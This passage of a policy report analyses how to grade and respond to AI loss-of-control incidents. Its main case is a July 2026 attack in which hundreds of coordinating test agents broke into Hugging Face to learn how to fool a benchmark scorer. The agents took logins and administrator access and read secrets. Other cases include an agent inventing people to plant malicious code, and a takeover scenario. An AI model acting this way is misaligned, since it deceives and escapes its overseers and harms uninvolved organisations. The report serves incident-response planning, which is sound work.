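The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 left unusually detailed records, so both measures can be tried on it. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the agents' shared message board. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on August 26, the same day that Wijk and colleagues' report appeared.

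### From one message to 700 attackers

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and some of those probably have no solution. Starting on July 7, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in a separate virtual computer. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another.

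| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main unapproved board |
| July 9, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted |
| July 9, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted |
| July 10 | OpenAI launches more agents; agents obtain 14 Hugging Face logins |
| July 11 | OpenAI launches more agents; the attack takes off |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents on the board stop at the same time |
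| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. About 1,200 have used the board, and about 700 of them have joined the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them joined the attack to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly expected the scorer to reject those answers as cheating, so the attack didn't improve their results. Unlike the rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario, these agents weren't gathering resources to pay for their own expansion.

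### A doubling time of about a day

The total grew from 53 agents three hours after the first message to about 1,200 at the end of July 13, which is 4.5 doublings in 118 hours. The average doubling time was about 26 hours, close to Case B's one day. At that rate, the total would have reached about 100,000 a week later, but activity on the board fell sharply toward the end of July 13.

The same records also give very different answers depending on the period.

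| Period | Agents | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First three hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next three hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| From then to the end of July 13 | 76 to about 1,200 | 29 hours |
| May 12 to the end of July 13 | 1 to about 1,200 | 6 days |

The last row starts with an earlier board, where an agent left the first known note during training. OpenAI cleared that board in early July when it rebuilt the software that hosted it, so one could treat the July board as a new outbreak. But the model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI writes in its technical report that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

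None of these figures measures reproduction, because the agents weren't copying themselves. The count rose whenever another agent found the board. Without the batches that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11, the count could have grown only if agents that were already running found the board.

The starting and ending figures in the calculation may not count the same thing. The 53 agents at the start had all posted messages. The ending figure of 1,200 is very close to 1,196, the number of transcripts OpenAI found when it searched for agents that had interacted with the board. Some of those agents may only have read it, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

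The total of 1,200 is also a cumulative count, and many agents stopped together early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, since so many agents were unlikely to use up their budgets at the same moment. The closest published figure to a count of active agents is 533, the number active on the board while the attack was spreading. If all 533 were running on the afternoon of July 11, the number of active agents had doubled about every 19 hours since early on July 9. The cumulative count therefore understates the growth before the peak and doesn't show the decline after it.

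The attack spread faster than the board did. On July 11, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they joined steadily rather than all at once. A responder measuring participation around midday might have found a doubling time of a few hours. But a rise from 20% to 90% is only a little over two doublings, and by then hardly any agents on the board were left to join.

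### What the agents held

The agents' holdings were partly OpenAI's own resources and partly new.

| Resource | What the agents had | Newly gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mostly the chips and virtual computers that OpenAI had given them | Mostly no |
| Hugging Face logins | 14, all with permission to change content | Yes |
| Hugging Face machines | Control of 41 workers, the units that process data for the site, and administrator-level access to parts of the wider system | Yes |
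| Hugging Face code | Copies of four private repositories | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Administrator access to a research cluster, and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created | Yes |

A grade based on chips gained would be close to zero, although the agents were using a lot of computing power. A grade based on all the chips in use would be high, but it would be just as high for a well-behaved test of the same size. OpenAI could also cut off this computing power by stopping the runs, which it began to do after investigating the July 19 alert.

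The agents' access grew quickly after they first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker on the afternoon of July 11. Going from one worker to 41 takes 5.4 doublings, so if they had reached all 41 by the end of July 13, the average doubling time was at most about ten hours. According to OpenAI, the agents also went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines, in under 13 hours. The worker count misses this change, which was the most important one because administrator rights over a cluster are far more useful to an attacker than a few dozen separate workers.

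The agents' level of access indicates the danger better than any of the doubling times for their number, because ten agents with administrator rights could have done Hugging Face more harm than 1,200 without them. The agents on the board had no working Hugging Face logins for roughly the first 35 hours after its first message.

However, the agents' access on one day was a poor guide to their access on the next. Early on July 11, they had 14 logins and controlled no workers. At that point, the number of cooperating agents was arguably the better warning. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. More agents could make more attempts, and once one attempt succeeded, the other agents could use the result.

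### What neither measure counts

Both measures miss what agents leave behind for others. By July 13 the agents had shared more than 5,000 files on the board, including tools that newcomers could use immediately. From July 13 to 19, agents turned to OpenAI's internal systems. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Many of the original agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, had stopped a week earlier. A responder who downgraded the incident when agent numbers fell on July 12 would have made a serious mistake.

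The two measures also don't show what kind of organisation the agents have got into, since the number of machines and the doubling time could be the same in a very different one. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

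Another omission is the cost of the investigation. By August 5, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours on it, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), equivalent to about 7,800 GPUs running nonstop from July 20. Infrastructure experts valued that computing time at $4 million to $15 million, with $7 million a likely figure.

On Apollo Research's scale, a loss of $7 million scores about 46 out of 100, below the 62 at which Bounded loss of control begins. Other losses, such as Hugging Face's own costs and OpenAI's delayed training runs, would raise the score, but the total would have to be 200 times as large to move the incident out of the lowest category.

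### How the grade depended on the count

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face looked like one from the outside, and counting them required OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack contains about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 25 per agent. Yet when the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it described a single autonomous agent. Nine days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also described a single agent.

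On August 5, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had worked together. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, takes the technical details from that conference as evidence of a collective sharing its discoveries rather than a single rogue agent. The next day, the Institute for Security and Technology published its grade for the Hugging Face attack, which was Level 2 on its scale of 0 to 5. It placed incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI at the same level.

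The Institute said it assigned Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and because all the incidents showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It listed exactly how the agents collaborated as an open question. Almost three weeks later, Wijk and colleagues published the figure of about 700 attackers.

The Institute knew that agents had collaborated, but not how many. The number alone might not have changed the grade, because the scale has no criterion for it. Coordination is one sign of Level 3, however, and the presence of two indicators together is another. The Institute had already identified both resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face attack. A stricter reader could therefore have chosen Level 3 on August 6. The later report makes that choice easier to defend, mainly because it documents hundreds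 of agents dividing up work and following one another's assignments.

The Institute doesn't appear to have revised the grade. Verma's December 3 post returns to the summer's incidents, but its summary is about how hard it is to detect loss of control and includes no new level.

Measuring growth by the number of attackers in public reports would have given a doubling time of just over four days between July 16 and August 26, even though the attack had ended before July 16.

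Küsters calls the Hugging Face incident the most consequential AI security incident to date, but thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If so, a much higher grade would not have brought the incident under those rules.

### Warning shot, near-takeover or governance failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that its models are approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control". This implies that the company doesn't count the July attack as real loss of control. Booth reports that observers consider it the first case of real loss of control outside a laboratory.

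In its technical report, OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier, attributing the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. In a test the company later built to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An outlier can still be a warning, but the more this incident depended on unusual test conditions, the less its growth figures show about how fast a similar group would form among agents in ordinary use.

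Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more alarmed. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped their test environments. Afterwards, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Cotra's argument depends on change between incidents rather than growth within one. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on long projects, whereas six months earlier the typical known case was a single agent that altered its own test or read an answer file. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company.

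If Cotra is right, the doubling time in July matters less than how much worse the next incident is. But a single jump is weak evidence about the size of the next one. "Halfway" also has no set unit of measurement, since it depends on which steps remain and how hard they are. Gaining a lasting hold on a company that is looking for intruders could be much harder than anything the agents did in July.

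Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures more important issues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects more specifically that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, and that a network rule can enforce a boundary that a prompt can only state. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* places the models at the highest level of the security company's own autonomy scale, but still mainly blames the people running them.

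These objections are persuasive about growth, since OpenAI's launch schedule explains much of the rise in numbers. They are less persuasive about access, because nobody at OpenAI chose to give the agents 14 Hugging Face logins or administrator rights over another company's machines.

### Smaller incidents and unapproved purchases

The Institute for Security and Technology found a much smaller incident more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. On August 4, UK AISI reported 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its own cybersecurity tests. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

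The incident was tiny by both measures, since the agent had only a few fake identities and none of its resources were growing. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project, and no one could have foreseen that from the agent's holdings or their past growth. The Institute identified three indicators in this incident: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in a single case is a Level 4 criterion, so the Institute's own scale arguably supports a grade above Level 2 here too.

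One of the Anthropic incidents shows how quickly that kind of reach can grow. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one case, software from the exercise was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. Growth from one system to 15 in an hour would mean a doubling time of about 15 minutes. But that rate depended on which systems happened to install the software, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

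In the same case, Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes an agent that succeeded, taking cryptocurrency during a test to pay the transaction fees for its task. Like the logins in the Hugging Face attack, the money was for finishing a task rather than starting a growing fund.

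In late 2025, an experimental agent called ROME at the Chinese technology company Alibaba diverted company machines to mine cryptocurrency, according to Currency, a South African news site. Engineers first assumed that a human hacker was responsible. Currency says ROME diverted the machines because it had learned that more computing power meant better results. That explanation is hard to reconcile with mining, which uses up computing power and produces money. Mining would have helped ROME gain computing power only if it had then spent the money on more machines, and Currency describes no such purchase.

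The DN42 incident is the closest known case to an agent buying computing power without approval. InfoQ (2026) traces it to a single credential with unrestricted rights to rent cloud servers and no spending limit. The credential permitted the rentals, though presumably nobody had approved the spending. InfoQ recommends giving agents credentials that can't rent expensive types of server. A firm limit of this kind would cap an agent's holdings before any incident began, so their growth rate would matter much less.

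## How long people take to detect and stop an incident

The 14-day response time in cases A, B and C was invented. In a real incident, people have to detect the system, confirm that the alarm is genuine, decide what to do, carry out the decision and then check that nothing remains. The durations of some of these stages have been measured, mostly in ordinary cyberattacks.

### From the first sign to the final check

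Detection often takes weeks. The cyberattacks that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). This figure covers detection alone and matches the invented one only by coincidence. For espionage the median was 122 days. Some spying software stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days companies typically keep their logs. Mandiant doesn't regard AI as the direct cause of the breaches it saw that year, so an unsanctioned AI system could be easier or harder to find than these attackers.

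In the Hugging Face case, about 11 days passed between the first message on the July board and the July 19 alert. Forlini recounts that on July 17, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might have lost data in the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate with hindsight, after studying what the agents had done.

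According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems on June 27. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. The company began permanently stopping the test 22 days later. Much of the delay therefore came from people who had seen part of the problem and judged it minor.

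The response to the July 19 alert was much faster. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. The responders acted before they had full confirmation, and connected the activity to Hugging Face only the next day.

OpenAI has since required responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is a target, and the company hasn't published how often its staff meet it. The rule should now lead to a pause in a case like the one in June, when the test continued because staff were unsure.

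How long it takes to carry out a decision depends heavily on who owns the machines. OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the test by July 20, within about a day and a half of the alert. After the Code Red worm of 2001, it took 16 days for most of the affected machines to be free of the weakness the worm had used, and thousands still had it six weeks later. In the Washington war game, the players needed a few months to get a rogue AI's servers unplugged around the world.

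The last stage, checking that nothing remains, has no typical duration. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the responsible family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Gruetzemacher argues that responders should neutralise a hostile system before they lift any restrictions, because otherwise the incident could restart from dormant copies. The only sure method he offers is to leave restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected infrastructure, and he doubts anyone would do this short of a near-existential disaster.

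### No agreed trigger for an emergency

The decision stage is hardest to quantify when governments are involved. In the July 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing the risk and no consensus on the best warning signs. Without a threshold, officials have to debate whether an incident is an emergency before they can treat it as one.

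Somani and colleagues also found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Their recommendations include shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly.

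Some of this work was only beginning more than a year later, in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote that it was developing severity-based triggers for escalation and clarifying who has the authority to pause a run or isolate a system. Rules like these might have changed the decision of June 27.

Governments have made some progress on deciding who would act in an incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. This would make it clearer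 who decides, but it would do little about copies of an openly available model running on other people's machines, which the developer could not shut down.

No one appears to have measured how long a government takes to decide to stop an unsanctioned AI system. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play senior US officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such an exercise could show how long officials deliberate, but not how long it takes to assemble the real officials.

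### Circuit breakers and escalation

The circuit breakers in Gruetzemacher's framework skip the decision stage because people made the decision beforehand. A breaker acts when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and people can reset it quickly. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

Escalation proceeds in steps, from isolating one system to disrupting networks to shutting down infrastructure. Each step requires approval from a higher level of authority and stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

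If a response has three steps and each takes six hours to approve, the approvals take 18 hours in total. In that time, Case C, which doubles every 90 days, would grow by less than 1%. A system that doubled every 2.2 hours, the rate that branching would imply for Palisade's copies, would grow about 300-fold, so officials approving the third step would face a far larger system than the one they had discussed at the first. A circuit breaker avoids the approval delay, but it still needs a measurement to trigger it.

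Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers mainly for accidents and escalation for hostile systems, because disconnecting the systems involved stops an accident, whereas an adversary adapts. The distinction is sensible, but it means a fast-growing hostile system gets the slower response. Gruetzemacher does allow circuit breakers with extreme thresholds for either type of incident when it has already damaged people's ability to respond. A less extreme option would be for automatic measures to hold a system back for a few hours while people decide whether to escalate.

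### What computer worms showed

Computer worms are the best-measured precedent for growth faster than human decisions. The number of machines infected by Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, a worm would grow from one machine to 75,000, roughly the number researchers observed infected with Slammer, in 2.3 minutes. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because it was using up the available network capacity, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

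People responded to Slammer quickly by normal standards. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. But an hour is more than 400 of Slammer's doubling times, so the blocking relieved congestion without limiting the spread. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have doubled fewer than two times in that hour.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a study from the same year, calculated how fast a response would have to be. Their model has one equation:

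di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. The result is the same S-shaped curve as for a system that runs into a ceiling. For a worm that tries addresses at random,

β = r × N ÷ 2³²

where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible addresses.

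Moore and colleagues based their main case on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts per second. At first, each infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes. Researchers measured a longer doubling time, 37 minutes, for the real worm.

The researchers simulated two ways to contain the worm and counted a response as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They required this result in 95% of simulations because chance in the first minutes makes some worms spread much faster than average.

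- **Blocking each infected machine after it is found** worked if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. With a longer delay, each machine infects more than one other before it is cut off, so the reproduction number is above one.
- **Blocking the worm's recognisable traffic everywhere** worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, because a single warning is enough to stop every copy.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. With the second method, a worm making 100 attempts per second left 18 minutes, and one making 1,000 left two. In the model, the faster worm doubles about every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's speed.

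Even these figures assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 largest networks, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, blocked the worm's traffic. When they reacted within a second, a worm that made 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines by spreading through the few routes that remained open.

An AI system that carries its own model is unlikely to spread as fast as the Slammer worm. Slammer fitted into a 404-byte message, whereas a full copy of Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Connections inside data centres can be much faster, though, and a copy that relies on a model running elsewhere doesn't have to transfer the model.

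### When human approval comes too late

The window formula gives the fastest growth that a particular response can handle. The response comes too late if the doubling time is shorter than

response time ÷ log₂(S*/S₀)

If the danger threshold is 64 times the system's current holdings, as in Cases B and C, the system is six doublings away from it. The limit on the doubling time is therefore one sixth of the response time.

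| Response | Time taken | Too late if holdings double faster than every |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| July 19 alert until OpenAI began stopping the runs | 5.6 hours | 56 minutes |
| First message on the July board until OpenAI began stopping the runs | About 11 days | 1.8 days |
| Median detection time for cyberattacks in 2025, with no time for action | 14 days | 2.3 days |

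If people need 5.6 hours to approve and begin a shutdown, and the alert comes when six doublings remain, they are too slow only for systems that double in less than about 56 minutes. Palisade's simulator had a doubling time of 53 minutes, so they would be slightly too late. The 2.2-hour doubling time would leave them 13 hours after the alert, and Case B would leave them six days.

In Case B, the responders are too late only in the last two rows, which include the time before anyone notices the incident. So for most of the growth rates that experiments have suggested so far, faster detection would save more time than removing the human from the decision.

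But if the alert comes late, when the system already holds a quarter of the threshold, only two doublings remain. The 5.6-hour response is then too slow for any system that doubles in less than 2.8 hours, including the one with the 2.2-hour doubling time. With one doubling left, as in Case A, the response succeeds only if it takes no longer than the system's doubling time.

The 5.6-hour figure is also favourable, because it covers only the time until the company began stopping the runs, not until the last agent stopped, and because OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on.

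### More places, more people to call

The window formula treats response time as fixed, but response time may increase as a system's holdings grow. One operator can stop a system in a single data centre, while stopping one spread across 20 countries may require 20 governments to act. Of the machines that researchers observed to be infected with the Slammer worm, 43% were in the United States and 12% were in South Korea, so American authorities acting alone could have reached fewer than half.

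Gruetzemacher writes that responding to a system spread across borders will require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He also expects the difficulty to increase abruptly. An incident that one data centre can't contain will probably involve many places, rather than two or three.

People have to start responding sooner if the response takes longer as the system grows. Suppose a system has 100 GPUs and doubles them every ten days, so it would reach 6,400 in 60 days. If the response always takes 14 days, people can wait 46 days and still stop the system before it reaches 6,400. If each doubling adds four days to the response, because more organisations have to take part, they can wait only about 33 days. By then the response would take about 27 days.

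The number of GPUs matters here only because larger systems tend to be more spread out. The worm simulations also suggest that which partners are recruited matters more than how many. Blocking by the 100 largest networks worked much better than blocking at the edges of more than 5,000 randomly chosen ones, because so much traffic passes through the largest.

Agreements made in advance could limit how much the response time grows. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that international bodies can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. It suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

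### The cost of stopping a harmless system

An automatic shutdown saves time in a real incident but causes needless damage in a false alarm. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine and what the shutdown would disrupt.

Suppose that pausing a test costs $50,000 in idle chips and lost work, and that failing to pause in a real incident costs $7 million, the likely value of the computing time that OpenAI spent on its investigation. Pausing every time is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 140 is genuine. If the automatic measure instead cuts off a region's networks and costs $1 billion, and one alarm in 140 is genuine, the incident it prevents would have to cost more than $140 billion for the measure to be worthwhile.

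Automation is furthest along at the low-cost end of this range. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues in its own systems. But a developer's internal pauses can still be expensive when they affect more than a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant costs and delays.

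Slammer was easy to block without disrupting much else, because few essential services used the same channel. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. An AI system that communicates through widely used cloud services would present the same problem.

The disruption a shutdown causes also depends on how quickly people can undo it. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. This makes sense after a real incident, but it prolongs the disruption from every false alarm.

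Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down electricity. A mistake could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that quick verification may be unlikely. Against a system that doubles every hour, these measures could therefore come too late, and stopping it would depend on less drastic measures taken while it was still small.

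## Grading by holdings, by growth, or by both

Other fields have long graded by size, speed, or both. Nuclear agencies grade the worst accidents by the amount of radioactive material released. Landslide researchers have a scale for speed alone, lung-cancer screening combines size with growth, and American health officials give each pandemic two separate scores. Each of these four approaches could be adapted for AI incidents, and a fifth option is to grade by the intervention window.

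None of the experts in these other fields proposed their rule for AI. The AI versions below were written for this report, as were the arguments that a defender "could" make for them.

### Holdings alone: the nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), whose designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Under the IAEA's 2009 manual, *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual*, an accident can reach the top four levels through the amount of radioactive material it releases. The manual converts each release into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second).

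| INES level | Approximate release, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to 500 |
| 5 | 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | More than 50,000 |

Nuclear accidents are better graded by the radioactive release than by the doses people receive, because a successful evacuation can keep doses small even in a terrible accident. Grading AI incidents by harm done has the same weakness as grading by dose. A system with 3,200 stolen GPUs would get a low grade if responders had protected everything it could damage.

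A weakness of grading by growth rate after losses is that the rate depends partly on defenders, who lower it when they remove copies quickly. Holdings also depend on what defenders do, but slowing a system's growth doesn't reduce what it already holds. The total release from a nuclear accident can never fall, whereas an AI system can lose everything it holds, so a holdings scale would have to specify whether it grades current or peak holdings.

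The main objection is that a grade based on size comes late. The Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011, and *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, dates the provisional Level 7 rating to April 12. NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* gives the estimated release as 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. The INES manual counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, so the total was equivalent to about 374,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. The rating took about a month even though this was more than seven times the Level 7 boundary.

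An AI scale could be late in the same way. Suppose the highest grade begins at 640 GPUs, a tenth of the danger threshold in the invented cases. Case B, which doubles daily from 100 GPUs, gets that grade after 2.7 days, leaving people 3.3 days before it passes the threshold. If a system doubled every 90 days, the same grade would leave them 299 days.

The IAEA reasonably replies that nobody should use INES to decide on an emergency response. Japan ordered the first evacuations on the day of the earthquake, a month before the Level 7 rating. A late grade does little harm if responders have some other basis for acting. But RAND researchers found no agreed trigger for an AI emergency, so officials could easily end up using a holdings grade as one.

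### Speed alone: landslides

Cruden and Varnes divided landslides into seven classes by speed. According to PreventionWeb's *Gravitational Mass Movement (‘Landslide’)*, their scale runs from 16 millimetres a year to 5 metres a second. Each of the five middle classes covers a hundredfold range, which gives the boundaries below. The last column shows how long a landslide at a steady speed would take to reach a house 500 metres away.

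| Class | Speed | Time to travel 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely rapid | Over 5 m per second | Under 100 seconds |
| Very rapid | 3 m per minute to 5 m per second | 100 seconds to 2.8 hours |
| Rapid | 1.8 m per hour to 3 m per minute | 2.8 hours to 12 days |
| Moderate | 13 m per month to 1.8 m per hour | 12 days to 3 years |
| Slow | 1.6 m per year to 13 m per month | 3 to 320 years |
| Very slow | 16 mm to 1.6 m per year | 320 to 32,000 years |
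| Extremely slow | Under 16 mm per year | Longer |

Speed is a natural basis for a landslide scale because it largely determines whether people can escape. Five metres a second is a fast run, so many people couldn't outrun an extremely rapid landslide. Almost anyone could walk away from one moving at 3 metres a minute, though they would have to leave their houses behind.

Someone who wanted to grade AI incidents by doubling time could similarly argue that fast growth leaves people little time to act. Wide bands would also make poor data less of a problem. If a band ran from one hour to 100 hours, responders could estimate B's doubling time as 12 hours or as two days and still put it in the right band. As long as investigators find a steady share of a system's copies, they can measure its growth without knowing its size.

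However, a speed class doesn't measure size. A falling boulder can be in the same class as the 1980 landslide at Mount St. Helens, which had a volume of 2.5 cubic kilometres. According to PreventionWeb, people mostly measure landslides by volume or area, with velocity as an additional measure. If AI incidents were graded by growth alone, a system that went from one GPU to two in an hour would outrank Case A, which had 3,200 GPUs.

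Speed alone doesn't determine the time to escape, either. People in a house 5 metres from a landslide moving at 1.8 metres an hour have 2.8 hours to escape, the same as people in a house 500 metres from one moving at 3 metres a minute. For an AI system, the equivalent of distance is the number of doublings left before it reaches the danger threshold, which depends on its holdings.

A defender of the speed rule could sensibly answer that responders should ignore systems below some minimum size, but the rule would then depend on size as well as speed.

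### Size and growth together: lung nodules

CT scans of smokers' lungs often show nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but sometimes cancerous. Doctors can't investigate all of them, so they choose by size and growth. NELSON, a large Dutch–Belgian screening trial, used cut-offs of 500 cubic millimetres (about a centimetre across) for volume and 400 days for doubling time, according to *Trade-off between benefits, harms and economic efficiency*.

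In lung cancer screening, the first scan shows only a nodule's size. *Stage- and histology-specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer* (de Nijs, ten Haaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which doctors referred people with nodules above 500 cubic millimetres for further investigation and rescanned nodules of 50 to 500 cubic millimetres after three months. Growth became part of the decision at repeat scans. A British trial, described in *UK Lung Cancer RCT Pilot Screening Trial*, had a similar rule. It referred people if a nodule either was larger than 500 cubic millimetres at the first scan or was later found to be doubling in less than 400 days.

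Some evidence suggests that this kind of rule works. An American trial followed up every nodule wider than 4 millimetres, and 27.3% of its screening results were positive, compared with 2.6% in NELSON. De Nijs and colleagues estimate with a computer model that NELSON was still about as good at detecting early cancers and preventing deaths. The trials also differed in whom they screened and how often, so these results can't be attributed to the use of growth alone. But doctors who waited for a second measurement seem to have avoided a lot of unnecessary follow-up with little loss of benefit to patients.

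*Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives newer European recommendations that replace the single 400-day cut-off with three. Doctors investigate if the doubling time is under 250 days at a three-month scan, under 400 days at six months or under 500 days at twelve months. Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, explain that a 600-day cut-off would be ideal if measurements were perfect. But over short intervals, small errors in volume cause large errors in the doubling time, so the cut-off has to be stricter to exclude harmless nodules. An AI scale could likewise require faster apparent growth when two counts are an hour apart than when they are a day apart.

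The main objection to the lung rule is that growth doesn't reliably indicate danger. Snoeckx and colleagues point out that some benign lymph nodes in the lung grow as fast as cancers. Cancers also often show no measurable growth at first. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 76 cancers found by screening, of which only 7% had grown measurably after three months. The reply is that doctors don't rely on one measurement. They rescan a nodule that hasn't grown, and they investigate one that is large enough whether or not it has grown.

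That reply depends on having time for another scan, and doctors know roughly how much time they have. Prokop and colleagues want to catch tumours before they reach 2 centimetres across, because outcomes worsen quickly at later stages. They calculated how fast a nodule at the top of each size class would have to grow to reach 2 centimetres before the next scan.

| Size at first scan | Next scan | Doubling time that would reach 2 cm by then |
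|---|---|---|
| 100 mm³ | 12 months | 68 days |
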